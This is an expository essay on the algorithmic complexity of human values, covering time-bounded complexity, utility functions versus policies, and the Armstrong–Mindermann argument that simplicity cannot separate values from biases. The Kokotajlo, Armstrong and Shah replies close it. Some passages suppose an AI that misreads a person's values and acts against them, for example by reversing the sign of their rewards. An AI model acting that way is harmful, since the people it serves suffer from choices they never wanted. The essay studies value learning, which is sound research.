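The simulation's score rises from about 17,400 bits to 17,800. A direct specification of a million bits that runs in a second scores 1,000,030, so the simulation still has a much lower score unless the chance events or the reading rule take very many bits to specify. Increasing the running time from a year on a supercomputer to longer than anyone could ever wait adds 314 bits, the equivalent of about 39 characters of text.

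Kt does rule out some shortcuts that plain Kolmogorov complexity allows. Under plain Kolmogorov complexity, a program can avoid storing h bits of chance outcomes by searching all 2^h possible histories, provided it has a short test for recognising the right one. Under Kt, the search can multiply the running time by 2^h, which adds h bits, so the total is no smaller. Simulating every quantum branch on an ordinary computer also takes a long time, because the number of steps can grow exponentially with the number of particles. If 10^80 particles required 2^(10^80) steps, Kt would add 10^80 bits. The figure of 10^120 steps is therefore reasonable only for a single history, and a program that simulates a single history needs a source for its chance events.

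Schmidhuber's speed prior adds a similar penalty to algorithmic probability by dividing each program's weight by its running time. But a running time of 10^120 steps again reduces the weight by a factor of 10^120, which is equivalent to adding 399 bits to the program's length. That is too little to outweigh an advantage of hundreds of thousands of bits.

### A fixed time limit

A stricter remedy is to ignore every program that takes more than t steps. If t is 3 × 10^25, the number of steps a supercomputer takes in a year, the simulation is excluded. The 8 GB language model still counts because it answers questions in seconds. The limit therefore removes the bound of 17,400 bits plus a reading rule but keeps the 64-billion-bit upper bound on an approximation of goodness.

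A time limit also makes the complexity of V computable. For a given t, we can run every program up to a certain length for t steps and see which ones output V. If none do, that proves no program of that length or shorter outputs V within t steps, so Chaitin's theorem doesn't rule out such a proof. In practice, nobody could check all 2^1,000,000 programs of a million bits.

The complexity of V now depends on the time limit t. Raising t allows slower programs, which may be shorter, so the complexity can only stay the same or fall. Someone who says that human values take at least a million bits therefore has to name a time limit as well as a reference machine.

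Computer scientists usually avoid choosing a specific time limit by letting the limit grow with the length of the string. Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, uses a measure that limits running time to some fixed polynomial in n, the length of the output. This works well for statements about longer and longer strings, but V is a single string. If V has a million bits, a limit of n² steps is 10^12, which takes about a quarter of an hour at 10^9 steps a second. A limit of n^20 steps is 10^120, which again allows the simulation. Both limits are polynomials, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

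A practical limit on running time is easier to defend for AI development than for philosophy. Developers know roughly how much computing power they have, and they can't use a specification that needs more. But under such a limit, the complexity of human values would fall whenever a faster computer made a shorter program usable, even if nobody's values had changed.

### Logical depth and epiplexity

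Some measures keep program length and running time separate. Bennett defines the logical depth of an object as, roughly, the running time of its shortest program. A string of a million 1s is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A record of coin flips is also shallow, since its shortest program just contains the record and prints it. A deep object has a short program that takes a long time to produce it. Bennett regards depth, not Kolmogorov complexity, as the measure of an object's complexity.

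The full definition allows programs that are slightly longer than the shortest. For a chosen number s, the depth of x is the shortest running time of any program for x that is compressible by less than s bits. Suppose that V is a million bits long and that its shortest program is the simulation, which takes 20,000 bits including the reading rule. Another program could contain V and print it at once. But that program is compressible by about 980,000 bits, because the simulation can generate it, so it doesn't count unless s is larger than that. On these assumptions, human values are simple and extremely deep.

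The evolutionary argument may support high logical depth better than it supports high Kolmogorov complexity. A long history of selection and learning is evidence of a long computation, which is what depth measures. It implies a long program only if the history also included many accidents. However, depth is measured in steps rather than bits, so it doesn't tell a developer how much to write down.

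*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of how much a learner with limited computing power can learn from data. It considers the shortest way to describe a dataset using a model that runs within a given amount of computation. The description has two parts, the model and the details that the model fails to predict. Epiplexity is the amount of information in the model, and time-bounded entropy is the amount in the unpredicted details.

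Coin flips have almost no epiplexity because there is nothing to learn from them. The output of a good random-number generator also has almost none, even though a short program produces it, because a learner without the secret starting value can't find the pattern. Finzi and colleagues also discuss AlphaZero, an AI system that learned board games such as chess by playing against itself. The rules and the learning algorithm are both short, so the trained system has low Kolmogorov complexity. But it is a large network that plays better than any human, so it seems wrong to say that it learned almost nothing.

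Human values might be like AlphaZero's knowledge of chess. Physics and evolution may be a short recipe for them, but an AI that can't run the recipe has to acquire the result in some other form, which could be large. Epiplexity can express this, and researchers can estimate it from how a network's errors fall during training. Finzi and colleagues developed it for choosing training data and don't apply it to human values. Applying it to values would require choosing a dataset and a limit on computation, and the same data can look random to one learner and structured to another. If the dataset were a record of people's moral judgements, the model would also have to learn grammar and a good deal about the world, so the dataset's epiplexity would include much more than V.

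## Is the object a utility function, a preference ordering or a policy?

Arbital states the complexity-of-value thesis in terms of an AI's "preferences or utility function", as if the two were interchangeable. But a ranking of outcomes, a utility function that agrees with the ranking, and the resulting behaviour are different functions, each with its own Kolmogorov complexity. These complexities can be nearly equal, or one can be small while another is infinite.

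### Rankings and utility functions

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, and a utility function U is a table that lists each one with its number. A short program can sort the table and print the ranking, R. Another short program can turn a ranking back into a utility function by giving each outcome the number of outcomes ranked below it. The commuter's three outcomes would then get 2, 1 and 0 instead of 10, 6 and 1. If U_R is the utility function we get in this way, then

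K(R) ≤ K(U) + c for every U that agrees with R, and K(U_R) ≤ K(R) + c.

The constant c covers the sorting or counting program and doesn't depend on the ranking. So the simplest utility function that agrees with a ranking is about as complex as the ranking.

Other utility functions that give the same ranking can be far more complex. There are 1,000 factorial ways to rank 1,000 outcomes without ties, or about 2^8,530, so anyone who already has the list of outcomes needs at most about 8,530 bits to specify a ranking. A utility function's complexity has no such limit, because each utility can have any number of digits. Multiplying the commuter's utilities by a number r with a million random decimal digits doesn't change the ranking. But anyone with the new table can recover r by dividing the top entry by 10, so the table must be about as complex as r, whose complexity is almost certainly about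 3.3 million bits.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this kind of ambiguity unproblematic because rescaling doesn't change the preference ordering. Economists came to a similar view for a different reason. If utility were an amount of pleasure, the factor r would be a fact about the commuter. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately enough, so social scientists should limit themselves to rankings.

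The natural measure is therefore the smallest K(U) among all the utility functions that count as equivalent. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, carry out a search of this kind for reward functions. They start from a complicated reward function and look for the equivalent one that is easiest for a person to read. Two reward functions count as equivalent if they differ only by potential shaping, which changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ as follows:

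new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Φ assigns every state an arbitrary number, and γ, which is slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. Over a whole run, the agent gains each state's Φ on arrival and loses it on departure, so only the starting state's Φ is left. The agent's choices can't affect that value, so the ranking of policies stays the same in every environment.

In one test, the agent moved around a 10 × 10 grid and received a reward of 1 at a goal square in the corner and 0 elsewhere. Random shaping made this reward function unrecognisable. If each of the 100 squares had a random 32-bit Φ, the shaping would add about 3,200 bits. Jenner and Gleave's program recovered something close to the original. It searched for rewards that were mostly near zero or that changed smoothly, since no program can minimise Kolmogorov complexity in general. When they applied the method to reward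 functions that another system had learned from simulated feedback, a lot of noise remained, and they concluded that much of it was probably real error in what the system had learned. So a complicated reward function may be a simple one altered by shaping or by errors in learning.

The minimum also depends on which functions count as equivalent. Jenner and Gleave note that a reward function for a single fixed task can be changed in more ways and still count as equivalent, such as by moving reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. This larger class may contain a simpler function, but that function might recommend different behaviour if the environment changed. Someone's values may therefore be less complex if they only have to apply in present circumstances.

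### Preferences between gambles

If the commuter assigns a utility of 10 to the best outcome, 6 to arriving dry but late, and 1 to the worst, they would rather be sure of arriving dry but late than toss a coin between the other two, because the coin toss has an expected utility of 5.5. If the 6 were a 4, the outcomes would keep their order, but the commuter would prefer the coin toss. Preferences between gambles therefore contain information that a ranking of outcomes lacks.

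The standard result about such preferences is due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Lopez-Wild, in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, gives its three conditions:

- The agent can compare any two gambles, and anyone who ranks Q at least as high as P, and R at least as high as Q, also ranks R at least as high as P.
- Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, does not reverse the preference between them.
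- No gamble is infinitely better or worse than another. If Q ranks between P and R, some mixture of P and R is no better than Q, and another is no worse.

Preferences meet these conditions exactly when there is a utility function u whose average value ranks all gambles in the same order as the preferences do. The preferences determine u except that it can be replaced with au + b, where a is positive. The online essay *Pinpointing Utility* compares this to choosing units and a zero point for time or position.

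We can remove this freedom by setting the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and that of the best to 1. Arriving dry but late, the commuter's middle outcome, then has a utility of (6 − 1)/(10 − 1) = 5/9, which means the commuter is indifferent between it and a gamble with a 5/9 chance of the best outcome and a 4/9 chance of the worst. A short program can rescale any equivalent utility function in this way, removing the million-digit factor r, so the rescaled version is at most a constant more complex than the simplest one.

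The 5/9, however, is a fact about the commuter's preferences. For someone else, the number might be a fraction with a million random digits, and specifying that person's preferences would take over three million bits even with three outcomes. But nobody's preferences are that precise. If utilities need to be accurate only to one part in a hundred, each takes less than seven bits, and 1,000 outcomes take about 6,600 bits at most. That is fewer than the 8,530 bits for an exact ranking, because outcomes with nearly equal utilities now count as tied.

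The classic proof shows that the 5/9 exists without showing how to calculate it from the commuter's preferences. Lopez-Wild proves that a program can calculate it if, for any simple gamble, another program can list everything the agent strictly prefers to it and everything the agent likes strictly less. The same method works for all such preferences, so the utility function is at most a constant more complex than the preferences, leaving aside an agent who is indifferent to everything. Lopez-Wild proves the converse, that a computable utility function gives computable preferences, only for sets of outcomes that meet an extra condition. It is not known whether this condition is necessary.

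### Ties that no program can detect

In economics, the outcomes are often bundles of goods in any quantity, so there are infinitely many. Richter and Wong (1996), in *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand*, prove that every computable preference over such bundles has a computable utility function, and that every computable utility function gives a computable preference. But their definition of a computable preference only requires a program that confirms that the agent strictly prefers x to y whenever this is true. If the two are tied, the program can run forever.

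A program can calculate utilities only to more and more digits. It eventually finds any difference between two utilities, but it can never confirm that they are equal, because the next digit might differ.

As an extreme example, suppose outcome n has a utility of 1/2^t if program n halts after t steps, and 0 if it never halts. A short program can calculate this utility to within 1/2^k by running program n for k steps. Outcome n is tied with an outcome of known utility 0 exactly when program n never halts, and no program can decide that in general. A preference ordering that includes these ties therefore has infinite complexity, even though the utility function might take only a few thousand bits.

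If the program only has to confirm strict preferences, the two complexities are again within a constant of each other. This weaker requirement is probably enough for human values, since people rarely need to rank two outcomes whose utilities agree to a million digits.

### From utility to policy

An agent that knows what it values and how its environment works can derive its behaviour by searching. In each situation, it predicts the results of every possible plan and takes the first step of the best one. If there are finitely many plans, the best policy π satisfies

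K(π) ≤ K(U) + K(E) + search procedure + a fixed overhead,

where E is a model of the environment.

Perfect play in Go has a short program. A Go board has 361 points, each of which is empty, black or white, so there are up to 3^361, or about 10^172, arrangements of stones. A table listing a move for each arrangement would not fit in the observable universe. But a program needs only the rules, the fact that winning is better than losing, and an instruction to search every possible continuation. The program might take 20,000 bits, though it would never finish running in practice.

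With infinitely many options, this bound can fail. Richter and Wong cite examples of computable utility functions that have no computable best bundle of goods within a budget. They prove that this can't happen if a mixture of two bundles is always at least as good as the worse of the two.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied how to infer a reward function from observed behaviour. *The Gradient's Learning from humans* quotes their view that a reward function defines a task better than a policy does, because it is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable" way to do so. This seems to conflict with the Go example, where the policy is hardly more complex than the goal.

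We can check how far apart the two can be. Suppose that π is the only optimal policy for a reward function R in environment E. Rearranging the bound on K(π) gives

K(R) ≥ K(π) − K(E) − c,

where c now includes the search procedure. In the other direction, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a reward function that pays 1 for doing whatever π would do and 0 for anything else. Its complexity is at most K(π) plus a constant. If the policy takes 60,000 bits and the environment takes 50,000, the simplest reward function that makes π the only optimal policy takes between about 10,000 and 60,000. The word "only" matters because, as The Gradient notes, every policy is optimal for a reward function that is zero everywhere.

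So in Kolmogorov's sense, a reward function can be much more succinct than the policy only if the environment is complex. Ng and Russell's claim makes more sense for policies that have to run at a useful speed. A Go program that picks good moves in seconds needs a large neural network or something similar, while its goal fits on one line. Reward functions also transfer better to new environments. If the commuter's bus route closes, the old policy is useless, but the old reward function still ranks the alternatives.

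The same bound weakens any argument from complicated behaviour to complicated values. A doctor's decisions would take many bits to describe, but most of those bits might be medical knowledge, which belongs to E. The doctor's goal could be simply to keep patients alive and out of pain. Behaviour can also be simpler than the values behind it. Someone with elaborate musical tastes who lives where there is no music never gets to act on them. Real people are also imperfect searchers, which makes it even harder to infer their values from what they do.

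### States, histories and human concepts

A utility function also needs a set of things to evaluate. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) criticises the common view that utility is a function of complete physical descriptions of the universe. If the universe consists of quarks but people care about beauty and consciousness, such a function has to contain a beauty detector and a consciousness detector. A utility function that takes human concepts as its input doesn't need these detectors.

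Let V_c be human values over situations described in human concepts, and let T be a program that translates a physical description into those concepts. Running T and then V_c gives values over physical states, V_p, so

K(V_p) ≤ K(V_c) + K(T) + a fixed overhead.

T might be far longer than V_c, so putting human concepts into the input can save as many bits as putting them into a programming language's library.

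It also matters whether the function evaluates states or histories. If the value of a history is the sum of the values of its moments, a short loop turns a function of states into a function of histories. But whether someone has kept a promise depends on what they said earlier, and whether something is novel depends on what has already happened. A function of the present state can capture these only if the state includes a record of the past.

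An agent's description of the world can also change as it learns. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis. De Blanc's example is an agent whose goal is to keep part of a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, and the goal would then have no clear meaning.

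De Blanc proposes looking for a translation from the new model to the old one. Each model lists hidden states, what each action does to them and what the agent observes. A program searches for translations in both directions that let each model predict the other's behaviour and observations as accurately as possible. The agent then evaluates a new state by translating it and applying the old utility function.

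De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, then discovers it has five. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the two ends correctly and matched the new middle position to each of the two old middle positions with a probability of about one half. The translated goal was still to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

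Where this method works, it limits how much longer a utility function's description can get when the model changes. The same search program finds the translation every time, so the new description is at most as long as the old one plus descriptions of the two models. For human values, the old model would have to describe the world in terms of friendship, pain and promises, and that description could be enormous even if the physics can be described briefly. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models.

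### Values that no program computes

Demski also argues against the assumption that utility must be computable. Suppose you get 10 units of utility for pressing a button on any day you like, but −10 if you never press it. We can write a history as an endless string, with a 1 for the day you press the button and a 0 for every other day. A program that reads this string can output 10 when it finds the 1. But if you never press the button, no finite number of 0s is enough to show that. A program that output −10 after reading a thousand 0s would be wrong about someone who pressed the button on day 1,001.

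No program computes this utility function, so its Kolmogorov complexity is infinite, even though one English sentence can describe it. If human values include a similar preference about the endless future, such as wanting humanity never to die out, K(V) could be infinite for a reason unrelated to the variety of things people care about.

Richter and Wong hold in *Computability, Definability, and Bounded Rationality* that such preferences are useless in practice: "I can't use a preference that I can't compute". Demski replies that an agent needs to compute only its expectations. In Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's framework, the agent assigns a value directly to each event, such as "I haven't pressed the button by Friday", and never has to evaluate a complete history. The value of an event must equal the average value of the ways it could happen, weighted by their probabilities.

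Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 1/4 to pressing the button on the first day, 1/8 to the second, 1/16 to the third and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never pressing it. The expected utility is 0 at the start. After three days without a press, the chance of ever pressing it falls to 1/9, and the expected utility falls to about −7.8. A short program can do this calculation for any day.

A reviewer of the essay pointed out that it doesn't work for every set of beliefs. Suppose someone picks a random program and presses the button on day n if the program halts after n steps. The chance of the button ever being pressed is then Ω, the halting probability, which no program can compute. The reviewer also doubted that we need uncomputable utility functions at all. Demski later acknowledged making the opposing view more extreme than necessary by including computability in it.

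In Demski's framework, the value of an event such as "the vaccine is approved" depends on what the agent thinks will happen next. A program that computes these values therefore has to contain much of what the agent believes about the world, so its length would reflect those beliefs as well as the agent's values.

### People without a consistent ordering

All of these comparisons assume that people have a consistent ordering, and many writers doubt it. Demski finds it hard to believe that humans have a utility function even approximately. *Against utility functions*, an online essay, argues that the term is at best an occasionally useful metaphor in human ethics and that people should stop using it there. Lopez-Wild reports two objections to the condition that people can compare any two gambles. The condition may demand too much of a finite mind, and some options may not be comparable.

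If someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, no utility function fits all three preferences, because tea's utility would have to be higher than itself. So we can't define the complexity of these preferences as the lowest Kolmogorov complexity among the utility functions that fit them.

Richter and Wong discuss a test for this kind of inconsistency in a shopper's choices. Someone who buys x when they could have afforded y has revealed a preference for x over y, and the Strong Axiom of Revealed Preference rules out cycles in these preferences. If the shopper always spends the whole budget, a finite record of purchases fits some well-behaved computable utility function exactly when it satisfies the axiom. But passing the test shows only that a utility function could describe those purchases.

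An inconsistent person's choices still have a Kolmogorov complexity, which can be much higher than that of any ordering. With 1,000 outcomes there are 499,500 pairs. If a person's choices between them had no pattern, recording them would take about 499,500 bits, compared with at most 8,530 for a ranking. Even if only 1% of the choices break the ranking at random, recording which ones takes about 40,000 bits, nearly five times as much as the ranking itself. Most of the complexity of a person's raw choices could therefore come from mistakes and passing moods.

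A defender of the complexity-of-value thesis can avoid this by measuring the complexity of a ranking derived from people's preferences, such as the one that fits their choices best or the one they would settle on after reflection. But different methods of deriving the ranking can give results with different complexities. K(V) therefore has no definite value until someone chooses a method, though the objection doesn't show that human values are simple.

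### Complex values and complex outcomes

It is easy to confuse the complexity of values with the complexity of the future they would lead to. If an agent chooses from a finite list of possible outcomes, then

K(best outcome) ≤ K(U) + K(list of possible outcomes) + a fixed overhead,

because a program can check the whole list and print the first outcome with the highest utility. So if the best outcome is very complex, either the values or the available options must be complex too. But simple values can lead to a complex outcome. Consider an agent that wants everything to stay exactly as it is now. Its utility function is 1 if nothing changes and 0 otherwise, which takes very few bits given a record of the present. The outcome it wants has all the complexity of the present world.

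Complex values can also lead to a simple outcome. Suppose an AI values a thousand goods, each of which takes many bits to define, but no amount of any one good is worth more than 1 unit. It also values recordings of one song, and each star turned into recordings adds another unit, without limit. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, the AI could provide all thousand goods using a small fraction of the stars and turn the rest into copies of the song. The resulting galaxy would be almost completely repetitive.

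A much shorter goal that included only the song would achieve all but about one part in 100 million of the possible value. If human values were like this, Arbital's thesis would be false however high K(V) was. But this assumes that total value is the sum of the values of the individual goods. If it is their product instead, a galaxy that contains the song and none of the other goods is worth nothing.

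## Can the simplest explanation of behaviour reveal a person's values?

One way to separate people's values from their mistakes is to look for the simplest explanation of their behaviour. When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Kolmogorov complexity makes this principle exact. We would consider every combination of values and mental habits that produces a person's behaviour, and choose the one with the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this method can't identify the person's values. They prove part of the argument and offer the rest as a conjecture, and most of the dispute is about the conjecture.

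### Planners and compatible pairs

In this argument, an agent consists of a reward function R, with values between −1 and 1, and a planner p. The planner maps reward functions to policies, so it contains all the agent's skill, limitations and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π, which means that an agent with that planner and reward function would follow π exactly.

A commuter catches the bus when it rains and walks when it is dry. The commuter might dislike getting wet, but suppose everyone who knows the commuter agrees that exercise is all the commuter cares about on the way to work, and that weakness of will explains the bus. Then the reward is 1 for walking and 0 for the bus in any weather, and the planner picks the better action on dry days and the worse one on wet days. We call this reward and planner the intended pair, because they divide the behaviour into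 values and biases in the way people would endorse.

Armstrong and Mindermann make the task as easy as they can by assuming that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. Watching the person for longer would therefore give the observer no new information.

### Every reward function fits every policy

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The planner that ignores its input and always returns π proves this. So a reward function that assigns 1 to walking in the rain and 0 to everything else is compatible with the commuter's behaviour, even though the commuter never walks in the rain.

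Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, but the ambiguity is worse than the familiar ones about an agent's rewards. Rescaling the rewards is harmless, and watching a rational agent in enough different environments can settle most other doubts about them. More environments don't help when we don't know how rational the agent is, because the policy already specifies what it does in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann treat the theorem as a case of David Hume's argument that facts about what is can't establish what ought to be.

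The ambiguity can lead to harmful choices. Suppose an AI must choose between two actions on someone's behalf. It knows that one is worth 1 and the other −1, but not which is which. The wrong choice is worse than the right one by 2. Tossing a coin gives an expected loss of 1, and no other rule can guarantee a smaller one. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a general version of this result, which Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. Whatever policy an AI follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest loss possible. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper thought this part added little to the 2017 theorem, and that the results about simplicity were the real contribution.

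Knowing how an agent works inside may not reveal its values either. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong describes an agent whose whole program is to press button A until an observer presses a switch, then press button B until the observer presses the switch again, and so on. The agent might value pressing A, with the switch acting like coercive brain surgery. It might instead value pressing B, with the switch freeing it from an obligation, or the switch might change which button it enjoys. All three descriptions fit the program. One commenter replied that the answer depends on whether the switch damages the agent's evolutionary fitness, but using fitness as the test is an assumption about what counts as damage.

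### Three degenerate pairs

Simplicity might still rule out the absurd explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann test this with three "degenerate" pairs, which fit any policy perfectly but reveal nothing about what the agent wants. The table shows the commuter's reward in each of these pairs and in the intended pair.

| Planner | Rain, bus | Rain, walk | Dry, bus | Dry, walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns the commuter's policy whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
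| Greedy: picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-greedy: picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Intended: picks the higher reward on dry days and the lower on wet days | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every row produces the bus on wet days and walking on dry ones. The greedy row simply rewards the commuter for following the policy. The anti-greedy row is its double negative, with the signs of both the planner and the rewards reversed. In general, the reversed planner −p does with any reward function what p would do with the negative of it, so

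−p(−R) = p(R).

An AI that tried to maximise the commuter's reward would act very differently depending on the row it used. With the intended row, it would encourage walking every day. With the indifferent row, it would have nothing to do, and with the greedy row, it would preserve the commuter's present habits, including any mistakes. With the anti-greedy row, it would send the commuter out on foot in the rain and put them on the bus when it was dry.

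### Why simplicity doesn't exclude them

The proof uses four operations on a compatible pair (p, R). Three run p on R to obtain π and then build one of the degenerate pairs from π. The fourth turns (p, R) into (−p, −R). Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if none of these operations raises the complexity of a pair by more than c bits.

Each operation is a fixed piece of code, so the condition is informative only if c is small. Armstrong and Mindermann ask for a c that seems intuitively low, but they don't give a number. The reviewer had objected that a constant in the submitted draft could be very large and asked for an upper bound. In most ordinary languages, picking the highest reward takes a single loop. Tromp's interpreter for a whole language takes only 232 bits, so a few hundred bits seems a fair guess for the four operations, though c could be enormous on a contrived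 reference machine.

Let (p, R) be the simplest compatible pair, and suppose that its complexity is 60,000 bits and c is 300. Applying one of the operations to it produces the indifferent pair, which therefore has a complexity of at most 60,300 bits. The indifferent pair is also compatible with π, so it has a complexity of at least 60,000 bits. By the same reasoning, the greedy and anti-greedy pairs are also within c bits of the minimum.

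A similar argument covers reversed signs. If (p, R) is any compatible pair, then (−p, −R) is compatible too, and its complexity is at most c bits higher. Reversing the signs twice restores the original pair, so the original is also at most c bits more complex than the reversed one. Hence

|K(−p, −R) − K(p, R)| ≤ c.

Reversing both parts of the intended pair gives a commuter who hates walking but usually acts against that preference, and so walks on every dry day. This explanation and the intended one differ in complexity by at most a few hundred bits.

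Small changes to the measure don't help. Levin's Kt, which counts running time as well as program length, still gives the indifferent pair a low score, because running it takes about as long as running the policy. Limiting only the reward function's complexity would still allow the indifferent pair, whose rewards are all zero, and limiting only the planner's would allow the greedy one. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex doesn't help either, because we can use one degenerate pair in some states and another in the rest. For the commuter, the planner could be indifferent on wet days and greedy on dry days, with a reward of 1 for walking when it is dry and 0 otherwise.

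### The unproved part

None of this shows that Occam's razor would select a degenerate pair. It shows that these pairs are close to the simplest one, which might be the intended pair. Any program for a compatible pair becomes a program for the policy if we add an instruction to run the planner on the reward function, so

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a fixed overhead.

No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs are close to this lower limit, and the proofs do not rule out that the intended pair is too.

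Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the simplest explanation of behaviour does not reveal a person's values, because in a reasonable language the complexity of the intended pair is not close to the minimum (Conjecture 9). They defend this informally, partly because formally defining the intended pair would come close to solving the problem of finding it.

Their main argument is that the intended pair contains a great deal of numerical information about bias. In one experiment they cite, the irrelevant last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much those people were willing to pay for goods. The effect appeared to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete pair has to specify the size of this bias for every product and person, as well as the sizes of all other biases. We can use the pair to calculate how far the person falls short of their own goals in each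 situation. For the commuter, the shortfall under the intended pair is 1 on wet days and 0 on dry days. The degenerate pairs give much simpler answers, since the shortfall is always 0 for the indifferent and greedy pairs and always one point a step for the anti-greedy pair.

They also argue that judgements about bias are partly accidents of culture and circumstance. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments. Even the order of questions can affect how people assess their own values. A particular pair would therefore contain information about whoever made the judgement as well as about the policy. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer values from behaviour, without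 success.

The reviewer complained that the submitted draft merely assumed that the information about bias was complex given the policy, but found the explanation convincing after reading the authors' response. The published paper calls the claim a conjecture.

### Kokotajlo's reply

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo accepted the results about degenerate pairs but argued that the conjecture doesn't follow from the evidence for it. His main objection was that the same reasoning would rule out using Occam's razor in physics. A physical theory consists of laws and initial conditions that together produce the history of the universe. Degenerate theories are easy to build. One starts from a void and has a law that specifies the whole of history. Another takes the whole of history as its initial condition and has laws that do nothing. Both can use the shortest description of history, so both are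 almost as simple as the best theory. Yet most people think that simplicity helps physicists find the true laws.

Kokotajlo also objected to each of the informal arguments. The intended pair could be very complex and still be the simplest way to produce the policy, because human behaviour is complex too. A pair specifies things that the policy doesn't, such as which actions are mistakes, but the shortest program for the policy might already contain the pair. Physicists haven't finished their search for a simple theory either.

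Kokotajlo called the alternative the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, which says that the intended pair is the simplest way to generate the policy. If it is true, the shortest way to write the indifferent planner's copy of π is as an instruction to run the intended planner on the intended reward function. A search through programs from shortest to longest would then find the intended pair just before the degenerate ones. Kokotajlo himself doubted the hypothesis, partly because a mature theory of the brain might have many components that don't divide neatly into a planner and a reward function. He claimed only that Armstrong and Mindermann hadn't ruled it out.

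People sometimes seem to infer values from the simplest explanation of behaviour. Kokotajlo gave the example of someone who claims to care about the poor but gives little, gives conspicuously and chooses ineffective charities. Many of us would conclude that the person wants to look generous, which is a simpler explanation than real concern plus a separate excuse for each fact.

### What Armstrong and Shah answered

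Armstrong replied that physicists and people who study values have different tasks. Physicists try to predict what happens, including in experiments that nobody performs. The corresponding task with a person is to predict their policy, and simplicity may be good enough for that. But people who study values must also divide the policy into values and biases. An observer with unlimited data and computing power could predict the policy but would still have to decide how to divide it.

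On the conjecture, Armstrong compared the pairs to compressed files. One file unpacks into a picture and a blank page, and a second unpacks into the same picture and another, detailed one. If the detailed picture is at least partly independent of the shared one, the second file has to be larger. The shared picture stands for the policy, and the detailed one for the record of biases. Kokotajlo answered that this assumed the point in dispute, since the record of biases might not be independent of the policy. Armstrong agreed that there could be a simple way to derive the record from the policy, but thought the failure to find one was evidence against its existence.

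The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that many pairs have about the same complexity as the intended one, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the intended pair were the simplest. Kokotajlo replied that a true physical theory also has countless variants with pointless additions, and choosing the simplest theory correctly rules these out because each addition makes the theory a few bits longer. Shah thought this plausible for physics with unlimited data but not for people. He wrote that physics may work by simple laws that stay the same whatever the initial conditions, but he would be "astonished" if people had a reward in their heads that drove everything they did.

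Another participant identified a more specific difference. In the history of the universe, we see the same laws act on an enormous number of different states. A planner acts on reward functions, but for any one person we see only a single policy and never the reward function. The commuter's intended planner and the indifferent planner produce the same policy for the reward function the commuter actually has and differ only on reward functions the commuter doesn't have, so nothing the commuter does can be evidence for one over the other.

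This doesn't prove the conjecture, because an agent's many choices may all serve the same goal. A perfect Go player's policy is a short search for winning moves, so its intended pair may well be the simplest compatible pair. The conjecture is therefore about humans in particular, and whether it is true depends on how closely the shortest program for human behaviour resembles a search for something people value.

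### How many extra bits?

We can state the disagreement exactly. If the policy and the pair are finite tables, a standard theorem gives

K(p, R) = K(π) + K(p, R | π*) + a term of constant size,

where π* is the shortest program for π. The middle term on the right is the number of extra bits needed to write down the pair for someone who already has that program. Conjecture 9 says that this number is large for the intended pair, and Kokotajlo's hypothesis implies that it is close to zero. It is much the same quantity as the reading rule in the simulation argument, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

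The intended pair doesn't have to be much more complex than the policy for Occam's razor to reject it. If it takes 5,000 more bits, a method that halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit makes it about 2^5,000 times less likely than a degenerate pair. But 5,000 bits is only 625 bytes, a small amount of text. This explains how Armstrong and Mindermann can hold that the intended pair is far from the simplest and still hope that "simple" additional assumptions would let an AI find it.

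Even if Kokotajlo's hypothesis is right, the problem of reversed signs remains. The intended pair would be simpler than its reverse by at most c bits, and a difference that small can depend on the language. Some programmers write goals as rewards to maximise and others as costs to minimise, and a language designed for costs could make the reversed pair shorter. The sign of an AI's values determines whether it helps people or works against them, whereas reversing a sign throughout a physical theory usually gives another way of writing the same theory.

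### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't justify these assumptions. People must already share some of them, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

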